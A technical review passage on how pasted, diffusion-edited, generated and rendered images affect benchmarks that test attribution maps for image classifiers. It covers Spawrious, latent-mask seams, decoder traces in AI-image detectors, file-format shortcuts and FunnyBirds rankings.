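A control for the seam must leave everything away from the border unchanged. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, trims 1 pixel from the mask, matches the object's brightness to its surroundings and slightly blurs the object. These steps may improve the picture, but comparing results with and without the whole procedure would mix the effects of changing the border and the interior. For an attribution test, the tester should change one step at a time. Poisson blending is unsuitable because it can recolour the whole dog.

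Li tested classifiers after blurring the mask and, in a separate comparison, after trimming it by 1 pixel. On the hardest set of object and background pairs, blurring changed the accuracy loss from 6.5 to 6.2 points, and trimming changed it from 6.6 to 6.8 points. Neither change was clearly different from zero, so the background result didn't depend much on the type of border. Attribution could still change when accuracy doesn't. Zhou, Booth and colleagues varied the visibility of watermarks in an attribution test (see the previous section), but varying a seam in this way is still a proposal.

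Soft borders may fall outside the training distribution of a BAM classifier trained on hard ones. Training a second classifier on soft borders would avoid this, but it would change the model that the maps explain. Reporting both results would be safer than reporting either alone.

### Measuring the model's response first

The most useful control is to measure how the seam affects the classifier's score before looking at the attribution map. The tester makes two versions of an image that differ only in the border and records how much the score to be explained differs between them. If it hardly changes, a bright outline in the map is much harder to defend as accurate. Large effects from different parts of the border can still cancel out, so it also helps to change those parts separately.

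This control gives an exact comparison for Integrated Gradients. The method's signed scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline, so between two versions of an image their total must change by exactly as much as the model's score. If the score stays the same but the dog's region gains attribution, either other regions have lost an equal amount or the tester has taken absolute values.

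Published attribution tests have measured how models respond to planted marks, but not to seams. *Feature salience* measured how much its networks relied on a watermark before comparing their attribution maps. It also computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark, then subtracted one from the other. In its published example, the watermark was almost the only structure left. The same subtraction would show where a seam changes a map.

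They also scored an edge filter alongside the attribution methods, and this control would be easy to add to BAM. The filter's output doesn't depend on the classifier, so its model contrast would be zero when both classifiers are scored on the same images. On input dependence, it would tend to fail when the pasted dog has stronger edges than the patch of scene it covers. Yang and Kim's random-mask baseline for this metric is 50%, and an edge filter would show how far below that a method could fall by responding to edges alone.

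## Does generating the whole image, as Spawrious does, solve the problem?

Generating the whole image avoids the cut-out seam, but it doesn't provide the masks and matched images that most tests of attribution methods need. To get these for generated images, researchers have had to cut and paste again. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images of dogs with backgrounds that predict the breed in training but are misleading in testing. They wanted to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds, not to test attribution methods.

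### From prompt to picture

Spawrious has four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) and six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Lynch and colleagues began with a prompt template with slots for fur, breed, pose, location and time of day. There are four options for fur (black, brown, white or unspecified), three for pose (sitting, running or unspecified) and six for time of day, which makes 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts for each breed in each location. Every prompt ends with the same style words, including "cinematic lighting" and "close-up".

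Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, generated the pictures, but some lacked the dog specified in the prompt. Lynch and colleagues therefore used a second model to caption each picture and kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". The finished set has 152,064 images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 3,168 for each of the 24 combinations of breed and background, with each combination counted once for each of two kinds of correlation.

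In the one-to-one kind, each breed has its own usual background. In the easy version, most training bulldogs are in deserts and most training labradors are on dirt. In the two training sets, 97% and 87% of the dogs have their breed's usual background, and the rest are on beaches, which all four breeds share. Some training methods can use the difference between the sets as a hint that the correlation is unreliable. In the test images, the bulldogs are on dirt and the labradors are in deserts. A classifier that used only the background would be right about 98% of the time on the first training set and 90% on the second, but it would get every test image wrong.

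In the many-to-many kind, two breeds share two backgrounds, with no exceptions. In the hard version, training bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches or in snow, while labradors and corgis are in mountains or deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier could use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds, then use the dog to choose between them. It would score 100% in training and 0% in testing. A correct attribution map for this classifier would have to show both the dog and the background. Kim and colleagues found that many methods do badly when an answer depends on such a combination.

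### Accuracy then and now

In 2023, Lynch and colleagues tried six training methods on the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The best reached 68.9% accuracy, and ordinary training reached 58.7%. The same classifiers scored 98% to 99% on new images that kept the training correlations. The mistakes also suggested that classifiers relied on the background. In the hard one-to-one version, for example, a classifier mistook a bulldog in the mountains for a dachshund, the breed it had usually seen there.

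Scores are now much higher. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reported these results for the hard many-to-many version. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst combination of breed and background.

| Classifier | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-50, older method using masks | 85.7% | 66.7% |
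| ResNet-50, AutoBackSwap | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| CLIP, no training on Spawrious | 92.8% | 79.9% |

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, reached 82.2% on average with another method, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. That 77.4% is 16 to 19 points higher than ordinary training scored in 2023 with the same type of network, so part of the progress comes from changes in the training set-up, not from methods designed to deal with misleading backgrounds.

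CLIP was trained on a large collection of captioned images, not on the Spawrious correlations. Roder and Schweighofer attribute its Spawrious score partly to the many dog pictures in such collections. On Waterbirds it averaged only 60.0%. Its success on Spawrious is of little help in testing attribution methods, because those tests need a classifier known to use the background.

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, cuts the dogs out of the training images, fills the holes and pastes the dogs onto other backgrounds. A small network trained on 400 roughly labelled images produces the masks. The method raised accuracy by 10.8 points on test images that have no seams, which fits the earlier evidence that pasting need not spoil a classifier's training. Realistic filling made little difference on Waterbirds, where using an image's average colour came within a few points of using a dedicated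 inpainting network.

### What whole-image generation fixes

Stable Diffusion generates the dog and the background of a Spawrious image together, so the image has no pasted border, no rim of an old background, and no mix of two photographs with different noise and compression histories. For the same reason, the light on the dog usually suits the scene, and the dog usually casts a shadow. The lighting can still be physically wrong, but there is no particular reason for errors to follow the dog's outline, as they do in a composite.

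Greater realism also makes attribution maps harder to judge, because it can put clues to the background on the dog itself. A white dog in a jungle may have a green tint, and a dog in snow may have snow on its fur. An attribution map that gives the dog high importance for the scene classifier is probably wrong in BAM, but it could be right for a generated image.

### What it loses for attribution tests

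Spawrious has no object masks or separate layers for the dog and the background. To compare AutoBackSwap with the older method in the table, Roder and Schweighofer had to produce masks with SAM3, a segmentation model. Estimated masks can be good enough for training. On a synthetic set of vehicles, AutoBackSwap averaged 95.3% with masks from its small network and 96.3% with exact ones. Mask errors affect an attribution score more, because it counts every pixel near the border as either dog or background.

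Generated images also don't come in matched pairs. If a tester reruns a prompt with "snow" in place of "jungle", the dog will usually change along with the background, so a difference between the two attribution maps could come from either change. Without matched pairs, the tester can't compute BAM's input dependence and input independence rates, because both need the same scene with the object removed.

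BAM's model contrast score would be easier to adapt. Each Spawrious image has a breed and a background, so a tester could train one classifier to predict the breed and another to predict the background, using data in which all 24 combinations are equally common. The tester could then compare the two classifiers' attribution maps on the same images. This would require a mask for every dog but no pasting.

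Spawrious's labels are less certain than BAM's because they record what was requested in the prompt. Finding "dog" in a caption doesn't confirm that the dog is a corgi, or that the ground is dirt and not desert. In BAM, people had labelled the objects and scenes before they were combined.

The generator may also introduce patterns that the template can't control. For example, it might tend to draw dogs smaller in mountains than on beaches. The dog's size would then be a clue to the background, even though the prompts don't specify size beyond asking for a close-up. Pose and visual style could also vary with the background. BAM avoids the problem with size by scaling its objects without regard to the scene.

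No one appears to have measured these habits in Spawrious, but BAM's check with objects on plain grey would be a good start. With six backgrounds, guessing would be right about 17% of the time. If a classifier trained to identify Spawrious backgrounds scored well above that on dogs with the backgrounds removed, the dogs themselves would contain information about their backgrounds.

Finally, all the images come from one generator and share traits that put them outside the distribution of the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining. An attribution method that works well on these images may work less well on photographs.

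### Attribution maps on Spawrious

Several studies have used attribution maps or other explanations with Spawrious, but none of those discussed here tests an attribution method against a known answer. Medina and colleagues trained two classifiers together, one to predict the breed and one to predict the background, and penalized overlap between the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps during training.

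This raised accuracy in the worst combination from 54.9% to 66.3%, which suggests that the maps contain some information about what the classifiers use. The evidence is weak because the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points for the new method. In the published examples, the breed classifier's map covers the dog and the other map covers the background. But the training rewarded this separation, so the examples can't confirm that Grad-CAM is accurate.

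*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) used a modified version of the Spawrious generator to make a similar set called Pawrious. In the training images, 90% of the companion dogs are in snow and 90% of the working dogs are in jungles. The study used the set to evaluate a classifier that explains its answers by image regions, not to compare attribution methods.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compressed the training images into synthetic ones suited to a particular pretrained model. For DINO-v2, which reached 81% on the test images after training on the full set, the synthetic images showed recognisable breeds. For MoCo-v3, which reached only 37%, little was clear except the backgrounds. Comparing the two models could be useful for testing attribution methods, since a good method should probably give the background more importance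 for MoCo-v3 than for DINO-v2. The comparison would again need masks.

### How Inference Dynamics brings pasting back

Wang and Lu needed matched pairs for their study of how long a visual cue goes on influencing a classifier. Each pair consists of an image and a version of it without the cue. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they could rebuild the image with another background. For the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, they had to take the pictures apart:

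1. A detector, DINO-X, found the dog, and a segmentation model, SAM 2.1, outlined it. Wang and Lu kept the mask only if the area shared by the two models' masks was more than 80% of the total area they covered.
2. They picked a second Spawrious image with a different background and removed its dog, along with a margin of 5 pixels. BrushNet, an inpainting model, filled the hole three times.
3. The detector searched each result for leftover or newly invented animals. They used the cleanest one, provided that it passed a fixed limit.
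4. They widened the first dog's mask by 3 pixels, softened its edge with a Gaussian blur and pasted the dog into the new scene with the compositing equation.

The result has many of the compositing artifacts that Spawrious avoided. The wider mask can carry over a thin rim of the old background, and the pasted dog keeps the lighting of its old scene. Its shadow is left behind in that scene, while the shadow of the dog that BrushNet removed may still be on the ground in the new one.

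Spawrious pairs are also less evenly matched than Waterbirds pairs. Both images in a Waterbirds pair are composites with the same cut-out bird and the same soft edge, so the seam is partly the same in both. In a Spawrious pair, only the second image is a composite. The same imbalance affects BAM's input dependence rate.

### Did the quality checks cover the seam?

Wang and Lu used automatic checks and a visual inspection. On Spawrious, the dog's pixels could change by no more than 3 brightness levels out of 255 on average. The dog's similarity to the original, measured with a separate image model, DINOv2, also had to be at least 0.93. The pixel check doesn't cover the seam, because it leaves out a 5-pixel band around the dog's outline, where softening the edge changes the pixels.

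For each dataset and editing method, Wang and Lu inspected 100 random pairs by eye and rejected any with a conspicuous halo, seam or inpainting error. If more than 5% failed, they revised the settings and inspected again. This should catch the worst cases, but the experiments on face-forgery detectors showed that a network can respond to borders much fainter than a conspicuous seam. Automatic editing also led to more rejected pairs on Spawrious than on the other two datasets, so the remaining images may be the ones with dogs that are easy to cut out.

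A final filter kept a pair only if replacing the background lowered the classifier's score for its original answer by at least 0.5. This ensures that the cue matters, but it could also favour pairs in which the pasting itself lowered the score.

Wang and Lu controlled for the editing by using the same procedure to replace a background with another of the same type, which edited the image without changing the cue. The curves from this sham edit did not show the pattern found for real cue removal. This is good evidence that editing alone doesn't produce the pattern, although the paper presents the curves as representative examples. Reporting the score lost to sham edits on Spawrious separately would show how much the pasting contributes there.

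### What the study measures, and whether the datasets agree

Wang and Lu run both images of a pair through the same classifier. At a chosen layer, they take the features at the cue's location in the second image and copy them into the run for the first. They then measure how much of the cue's effect this removes:

W = (original score − score after copying) / (original score − score without the cue)

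Suppose the score is 8 with the original background and 5 with the new one. If copying features at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.6, then W is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so most of the background's effect still depends on the features at its own location. If copying at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" when W is 0.2 or less for three layers in a row. They also measure the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's location.

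The table shows how often the difference spread out before the cue locked in, and how often the cue locked in at all. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Dataset | Spread first, ResNet-50 | Spread first, ViT-B/16 | Locked in, ResNet-50 | Locked in, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.7% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| UrbanCars | 79.6% | 82.9% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Spawrious | 78.4% | 81.6% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
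| ImageNet-9 | 76.9% | 80.3% | 83.8% | 87.1% |

Spawrious is within about 1 point of UrbanCars in every column. The typical depth of lock-in is also similar, at 0.64 of the way through ResNet-50 for Spawrious, 0.61 for Waterbirds and 0.66 for UrbanCars. The findings agree, but they don't show that seam-free images and composites give the same results, because every pair in the table includes at least one composite.

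The agreement may also be partly due to the networks' architecture. In a standard vision transformer, the answer comes from a special class token, which Wang and Lu never replace, so copying the other tokens after the last block can't change the answer, whatever the images look like. This doesn't explain why lock-in typically begins much earlier, but it makes some loss of control inevitable.

Wang and Lu compared two ways of choosing the replacement background on 2,312 pairs and found that the choice noticeably affected individual images. Images locked in in a similar order under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but the depth at which they did so changed by more than a tenth of the network for about 40% of pairs. A tester who builds matched pairs for attribution methods should likewise try several backgrounds for each object.

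The study doesn't evaluate attribution maps, but it raises a question about Grad-CAM, which works at the last convolutional layer. If a background has locked in by then and remains so, most of its effect reaches the answer through features located over the dog. Grad-CAM could then highlight the dog even though the decisive information came from the background. Wang and Lu similarly warn that a map may keep highlighting a cue's location after that location no longer controls the answer. Computing Grad-CAM maps for their pairs would test this directly.

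### Rendered scenes as a third route

A 3D renderer can provide exact masks without pasting, because it calculates which object is visible at each pixel. It can also draw the same dog, in the same pose and from the same camera position, in two scenes. The light and shadow change with the scene, and removing the dog leaves no hole to fill.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced FunnyBirds in 2023 to test explanation methods. It builds cartoon-like birds from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A tester can remove a part, render the bird again and see how much the classifier's score changes. PUG, by Bordes and colleagues (2023), uses the Unreal game engine to place objects such as animals in more realistic surroundings.

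Even in a rendered image, light reflected from the surroundings falls on the dog, so the dog's pixels may still contain information about the background. But a tester can turn off the shadow or keep the lighting fixed and measure the effect, which a text prompt doesn't reliably allow. The main drawbacks are that rendering requires 3D models of every object and scene, and that the pictures may look less like photographs than either composites or generated images do.

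## Are diffusion-edited backgrounds cleaner than pasted ones?

Using a diffusion model to replace a background avoids the hard cut-out edge of a pasted object, but it usually changes every pixel, including those of the object the tester wanted to keep. The tester can restore the object's original pixels, but the result is then a composite again.

### How a latent diffusion model replaces a background

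A latent diffusion model works on a compressed code of the image, called its latents, instead of on pixels. An autoencoder converts between the two. Its encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into roughly one cell of a smaller grid, and its decoder turns the grid back into an image. Each block contains 192 numbers, three colour values for each of its 64 pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeps 4 numbers per cell, and the newer FLUX.1 keeps 16.

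Suppose a tester wants to move a dog from a lawn to a beach without cutting it out:

1. The encoder compresses the photograph, and the program shrinks the mask to the size of the grid. Here the mask m is 1 on the background and 0 on the dog.
2. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a prompt such as "a beach".
3. After each step, the program keeps the model's result in the background and overwrites the dog's cells with the dog's original code, plus the amount of noise that suits that step.
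4. The decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, write the third step as

z = m · (generated latents) + (1 − m) · (original latents)

This applies the same compositing equation to the latent code instead of the pixels. The model can fit the beach to the dog, for example by painting a shadow on the sand, but it can do little to relight the dog because the program overwrites the dog's cells at every step.

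### Why the kept object changes too

Even if the edit leaves the dog's code unchanged, the dog's pixels in the finished picture differ from the originals, because the autoencoder does not reproduce an image exactly when it encodes and decodes it.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain the loss by treating a photograph as a scene plus random sensor noise. The code has little room for noise, so photographs that differ only in noise get nearly the same code. Suppose a pixel has brightness 97, 100 and 103 in three such photographs. A decoder that minimises squared error does best by returning the average, 100, for all three. In general,

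total variance = variance between codes + average variance within a code

and the decoder reproduces only the first part. Most of what it loses is fine, pixel-to-pixel variation, including the sensor pattern that investigators use to identify cameras.

Measurements support this argument, although it isn't guaranteed to hold for real autoencoders, which are also trained on objectives other than squared error. For three autoencoders, including those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1, the error from encoding and decoding a picture correlated at about 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in it. The process should therefore distort a dog's fur more than a plain wall.

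Nebioglu and colleagues also measured how much each stage of an edit shifts the frequency statistics of the region outside the mask, which is the object when a tester replaces a background. The round trip alone accounted for 97.3% of the shift, and running the denoiser with that region's code held fixed added 1.6%. Measured by pixel differences, 43% of the total change in an edited picture lay outside the mask. Half of their masks covered less than about 4% of the image, so faint changes across the rest of the picture added up.

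### Seams in the latents

Mixing two codes under a mask can also leave a seam. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, point out that mixing codes gives the same picture as mixing pixels only if the decoder is simple enough. If a decoder squares its input, for example, the codes 8 and 12 become brightness 64 and 144. Mixing those two pixels equally gives 104, but mixing the codes equally gives 10, which decodes to 100.

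Real decoders combine information from distant cells. When Bradbury and Zhong changed one cell of FLUX.1's code for a 256-by-256 image, half of the effect on the picture (measured as energy) fell within about 16 pixels, and 90% fell within about 105 pixels. The new beach can therefore affect the dog's pixels. The encoder has a similar reach, so the dog's cells also contain some information about the old lawn. This leftover information is like the rim of old background around a badly cut object, but fainter and much wider.

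The shrunken mask also cannot follow a whisker 2 pixels wide, because each of its cells covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

Bradbury and Zhong measured the damage from mixing alone by mixing the codes of two existing images and comparing the decoded picture with the correct composite. With hard masks, the typical error was about 10 brightness levels out of 255. Their small correction network, which predicts separate mixing weights for each number in a cell and then adjusts the result, reduced this to about 4. The errors were largest at the mask's border and faded slowly on both sides. In one published example, the background deteriorated far from the border. These figures are for FLUX.1's autoencoder, and Bradbury and Zhong say simple mixing worked well enough with earlier models.

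*PixPerfect* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults in finished edits: colour shifts, mismatched grain and visible seams. It found that FLUX.1's larger code often made these faults worse. Nebioglu and colleagues, however, found a weaker trace outside the edit with FLUX.1 than with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A better autoencoder can apparently reproduce the unedited region more faithfully and still produce a worse border.

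Wang and colleagues predict that an edited region will be smoother than an authentic one, with a spike in local contrast along the border between them. Their proof assumes that the authentic region keeps its sensor noise. But in the editing process they describe, the decoder also regenerates the authentic region, and encoding and decoding the image removes much of that noise. The predicted difference in smoothness should therefore be clearest when someone has restored the original pixels outside the edit.

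### Which trace does a detector respond to?

An edited picture can contain generated content, a trace left by the decoder in the unedited region, and a seam. Nebioglu and colleagues made versions of the same kind of picture with different combinations of these three features, then ran them through Corvi2023, a detector that classifies images as real or AI-generated.

| Version | Generated content | Decoder's trace outside the edit | Seam | Classified as fake |
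|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph after a round trip | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Edit with the original pixels restored inside the mask | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Edit with the original pixels restored outside the mask | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Edit by a model that works directly on pixels | Yes | No | No | 10% |

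Replacing all the generated content with the original photograph lowered the detector's rate only from 89% to 88%. Keeping the generated content and restoring the rest of the picture changed the rate by 78 points, so the detector was responding almost entirely to the round trip.

"No seam" in the table means that nobody pasted pixels after the edit, so a standard edit may still have a fault where the codes were mixed. The table has no version with only a seam, because there is no seam without a difference between the two sides. The last row comes from a different generator, RePaint, so its content differs from the other edits.

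The detector DDA labeled 94% of the real photographs that had only been through a round trip as fake, compared with 68% for C2P-CLIP and 61% for SPAI. SPAI and another detector, B-Free, gave more weight to generated content than Corvi2023 did, but the decoder's trace still influenced them about twice as much as that content did.

Further tests support the conclusion that detection did not depend on the seam. Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels, then tried seven ways of blending the border. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Softening the border raised Corvi2023's accuracy slightly, from 55.4% to 59.3%. If the detector had relied on a hard edge, softening should have lowered its accuracy.

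### Why face-forgery detectors behave differently

The face-forgery detectors discussed earlier responded strongly to seams, while detectors like Corvi2023 hardly did. These results are compatible because the two groups learned from different forgeries. Many of the forged faces in the first group's training data had been blended into real frames, so a seam predicted the label. The second group learned mainly from images that a model had generated as a whole, which have no seam but can carry a decoder's trace across the entire picture.

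The seams also differed in strength. Nebioglu and colleagues trained four networks on edits with the original pixels restored outside the mask. All the fakes in this training set and none of the real photographs had a pasted border, so the border predicted the label perfectly. Yet the networks reached only 63% to 75% accuracy on new images of the same kind, compared with 82% to 98% for networks trained and tested on standard edits. In the face experiment, the pasted region was at least 10% brighter than its surroundings, whereas inpainting is meant to match them. The weaker contrast probably makes an inpainted border harder to learn, though short training may also explain the low accuracy, since three of the four networks made only three passes through the data.

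None of these tests used an object classifier. Training on ordinary photographs doesn't teach a classifier to recognize a decoder's trace, but the loss of fine texture could still change its scores. A tester can measure this by comparing the classifier's scores for each photograph before and after a round trip through the encoder and decoder.

### Keep the decoded object or restore the original?

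Someone building a benchmark has to choose which version of the object to use. Restoring its original pixels gives

I = M · (original photograph) + (1 − M) · (decoded edit)

where M is 1 on the object. The object is then identical to the one in the photograph, apart from any soft edge. But this is ordinary compositing with a generated background, so the object has a camera's noise, the background has a decoder's smoothness, and the change between them follows the object's outline. Zheng and colleagues note that small differences in colour and texture often become more visible when someone pastes the edited region back into the source image.

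Even when an editing program restores the object's original pixels, a diffusion-edited image still has advantages over a pasted one. The generator drew the background around that particular object, so it could add a shadow and fairly suitable colours near the border. Some programs make this restoration optional, so benchmark builders should report whether they used it, because two benchmarks made with the same model can differ in this setting.

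Keeping the decoded object avoids the pasted border but complicates comparisons between matched images. Suppose a tester compares the attribution map for a dog on its original lawn with the map for the same dog on a generated beach. If the dog's importance changes, the cause may be the new background or the autoencoder, which has processed only the beach image. A proposed control is to pass the lawn photograph through the same autoencoder, although every image would then lose some detail. The dog's pixels would still differ slightly between the two images, because the decoder also draws on nearby background cells.

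A model that works directly on pixels avoids the round trip. RePaint is one, but it took about nine minutes to edit a 256-by-256 image on an older graphics card, where latent models needed less than 30 seconds for larger images. RePaint also typically needs a separate model for each kind of image.

### Does the mask show what changed?

The mask for a diffusion edit marks the area the tester wanted to change, which may differ from the area the tool changed. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared 368 edited photographs with their originals and measured how much of the changed area lay outside the mask.

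| Tool | Task | Images | Median share of changed area outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Inserting an object | 183 | 34.5% |
| FLUX | Inpainting under a mask | 135 | 1.14% |
| Bria | Inpainting under a mask | 50 | 0.19% |

The large difference may come from the task as well as the tool, because only GPT Image 2 inserted objects. In 37 of the 368 images, more of the change fell outside the mask than inside it.

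Such leakage can make a correct attribution map score badly. Suppose a mask covers 1,000 pixels and the tool changes 1,000 pixels, 655 of them inside the mask and 345 outside. Suppose also that the model responds equally to every changed pixel. One map highlights exactly those pixels, and another simply fills the mask:

| Map | Share of importance inside the mask | Overlap with the mask |
|---|---|---|
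| Highlights every changed pixel | 65.5% | 48.7% |
| Fills the mask | 100% | 100% |

The first map is correct but gets the lower score. Kuturin and colleagues did not measure how much leakage distorted their own scores. Their conclusions held when they left out 15 images that the tool had completely redrawn, but leakage affected many more images than those. Leakage also varied with the size of the edit, since GPT Image 2 made 78 of the 101 images in the "small" group. Comparing small and large edits on this set therefore partly means comparing tools.

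When a background edit leaks, it alters the object too. A tester who relies on the mask would then record a false positive when an attribution map correctly shows the model's response to the altered object.

A tester could instead make a mask of the actual changes by subtracting the original image from the edited one. This needs a threshold, because encoding and decoding an image or saving it in a lossy format changes almost every pixel slightly. In the set audited by Kuturin and colleagues, the median difference was 59 brightness levels inside the edit mask and 1.6 outside it. A threshold of 5 would separate the two regions in most images, but it would also discard the kind of faint, widespread change that Corvi2023 responded to.

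When a model uses such a widespread trace, a mask of the edited region is the wrong ground truth for its attributions, and an overlap score may not reveal the mistake. Nebioglu and colleagues trained an EfficientNet that classified 95.2% of images correctly when the fakes were standard edits. Restoring the pixels outside the mask lowered its accuracy to 56.7%, so the network had relied mainly on the unedited region. Yet its Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap score of 0.466 with the edit masks, close to the 0.486 scored by an EfficientNet trained on the restored images, where the unedited region was no help.

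### File formats can become a shortcut

How a picture was saved can also reveal whether it has been edited. Kuturin and colleagues collected 169,751 real product-review photographs, which arrived as WebP files, and generated 16,776 images, which they stored as JPEGs. They trained a detector on most of these images and tested it on products that were not in the training data. It scored 0.9999 on PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector finds the generated images without flagging real ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would have given about 0.09.

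Converting the generated test images to WebP lowered the near-perfect score to 0.7254. The same conversion changed the scores of five publicly available detectors by at most 0.07, so it had not simply destroyed the evidence of generation, and most of the near-perfect score had come from telling the file formats apart.

Converting only the generated training images to WebP did not solve the problem, because the retrained detector learned to recognise the conversion. It did well on converted images but gave the median generated image in its original format a 0.04% probability of being fake. Applying the same final resizing and compression to both real and generated images raised the average score over three training runs from 0.680 to 0.892 on files in their original formats. Even then, 33% of images switched between "real" and "fake" when Kuturin and colleagues saved them in different ways.

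A benchmark with edited backgrounds can have the same fault if its originals are JPEGs and its edits come straight from a generator. A model can use this difference as a clue, just as it can use a seam, if only some kinds of scene have been edited. It is safest to resize and save every image in the same way. Nebioglu and colleagues, for example, saved all their versions with identical JPEG settings. This gives every image the same last step but cannot remove every difference left by earlier processing.

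### How benchmarks check their edits

ImageNet-E and ObjectCompose use diffusion models to change the scene around an object. For the COinCO dataset, introduced in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) instead kept the scene and replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object from a randomly chosen category. They cropped the photograph around the object, used Stable Diffusion 2 to inpaint a slightly enlarged box, and blended the result back into the original, so each finished image is a composite. Using a box instead of the object's outline reduced leftover traces of the old object.

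Yang and colleagues then used an object detector, YOLOv8x, to check that the new object was inside the box. If YOLOv8x didn't find it, they generated the object again, up to twice more, and added a second check by Molmo, a model that can answer questions about images. They discarded the picture after three failures. To test the checks, people labelled 1,000 images. YOLOv8x agreed with their labels on 76.4% of the images and Molmo on 82.6%.

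These checks test the object's identity, but not the border or the pixels outside the box. They also change the mix of images. Animals and food passed more often than furniture and appliances, and the success rate depended on which object was being replaced. Yang and colleagues requested categories at random, but the images that passed were no longer a random mix, which could bring back the correlation between object and scene in an attribution benchmark.

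Inspection by eye is also a weak check for faint traces. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 people judged whether single images were real or edited. They correctly identified 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the edits with restored pixels, and they mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edits.

A learned inpainting model can also put evidence for the old label back into a background that is supposed to contain no object. It predicts the missing region from its surroundings, so after a fish is removed from a reef, it may paint another fish or something that suggests one. The copied strips that Xiao and colleagues used to cover removed objects in ImageNet-9 may be obvious, but they largely avoid this problem because they add little that was not already in the picture.

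A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 17.8% of ImageNet-9 images after the objects were removed and the gaps were tiled with background, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A tester could fill the same gaps with a diffusion model instead and run the same classifier. A clearly higher score would suggest that the diffusion model had added clues about the missing object.

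## Do more realistic images change which attribution methods look good?

The ranking of attribution methods changes a good deal with the model and the metric, even when the kind of image stays the same. It is harder to say whether realism also changes the ranking, because none of the studies discussed here reports scores for the same methods on the same pictures at several levels of realism. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect.

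### Does failing an easy test predict failing a harder one?

Yang and Kim argue that BAM is an easier test than real images, so a method that fails BAM will probably fail harder tests too. They do not claim that a method that does well on BAM will give correct maps for real photographs.

It is reasonable to expect a method that fails on composites to fail on photographs too, if photographs pose all the same difficulties and more. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline tends to exaggerate the importance of bright objects, and photographs also contain bright objects, so that failure should carry over. But composites also pose difficulties that photographs don't. If a method fails because it highlights the seam around a pasted dog, that failure may not occur on photographs, which have no such seam.

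A test can also be hard without being realistic. Kim and colleagues' combination tests used only simple drawn images, yet many methods did badly on them.

A method can also pass a test without showing what the model uses. In some tests the right answer is the planted object, which often stands out, so a method that highlights whatever is conspicuous can score well. Kuturin and colleagues measured this effect on 200 photographs with local AI edits. They included control maps made without using the detector, one showing the picture's edges and another a blob at its centre. The edge map's highest point fell inside the edited region in 65% of images, compared with 60.5% for occlusion, the best attribution method that returned a map for every image. Yet blurring the regions the edge map highlighted had no clearly greater effect on the detector's score than blurring random regions.

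### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) also tried more photorealistic versions of the rendered birds in *FunnyBirds*, with real background images and textured parts. They report that their results were "largely unaffected", which they attribute to the networks learning to ignore the additions, so they kept the simpler version.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Without reported scores for the realistic versions, we can't tell whether the order of the methods stayed the same or only the overall pattern of results did. A cartoon bird in front of a photograph may also stand out more than one in a cartoon scene.

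The published version has 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Some of the training images lack parts, so a bird without a beak is not out-of-distribution relative to the FunnyBirds training set. The overall score for an attribution method averages three things:

- Completeness: whether the map picks out the parts that the classifier needs and leaves out those it doesn't.
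- Correctness: whether the parts with more attribution are the ones whose removal lowers the score more.
- Contrastivity: whether maps for different species highlight the parts belonging to each.

Here are the overall scores for four methods on three networks:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
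| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the number of places a method moves. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Between VGG16 and ResNet-50 each of the four methods moves by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Between ViT-B/16 and either of the other networks it is 0.4. The images are the same throughout, so realism can't explain these differences.

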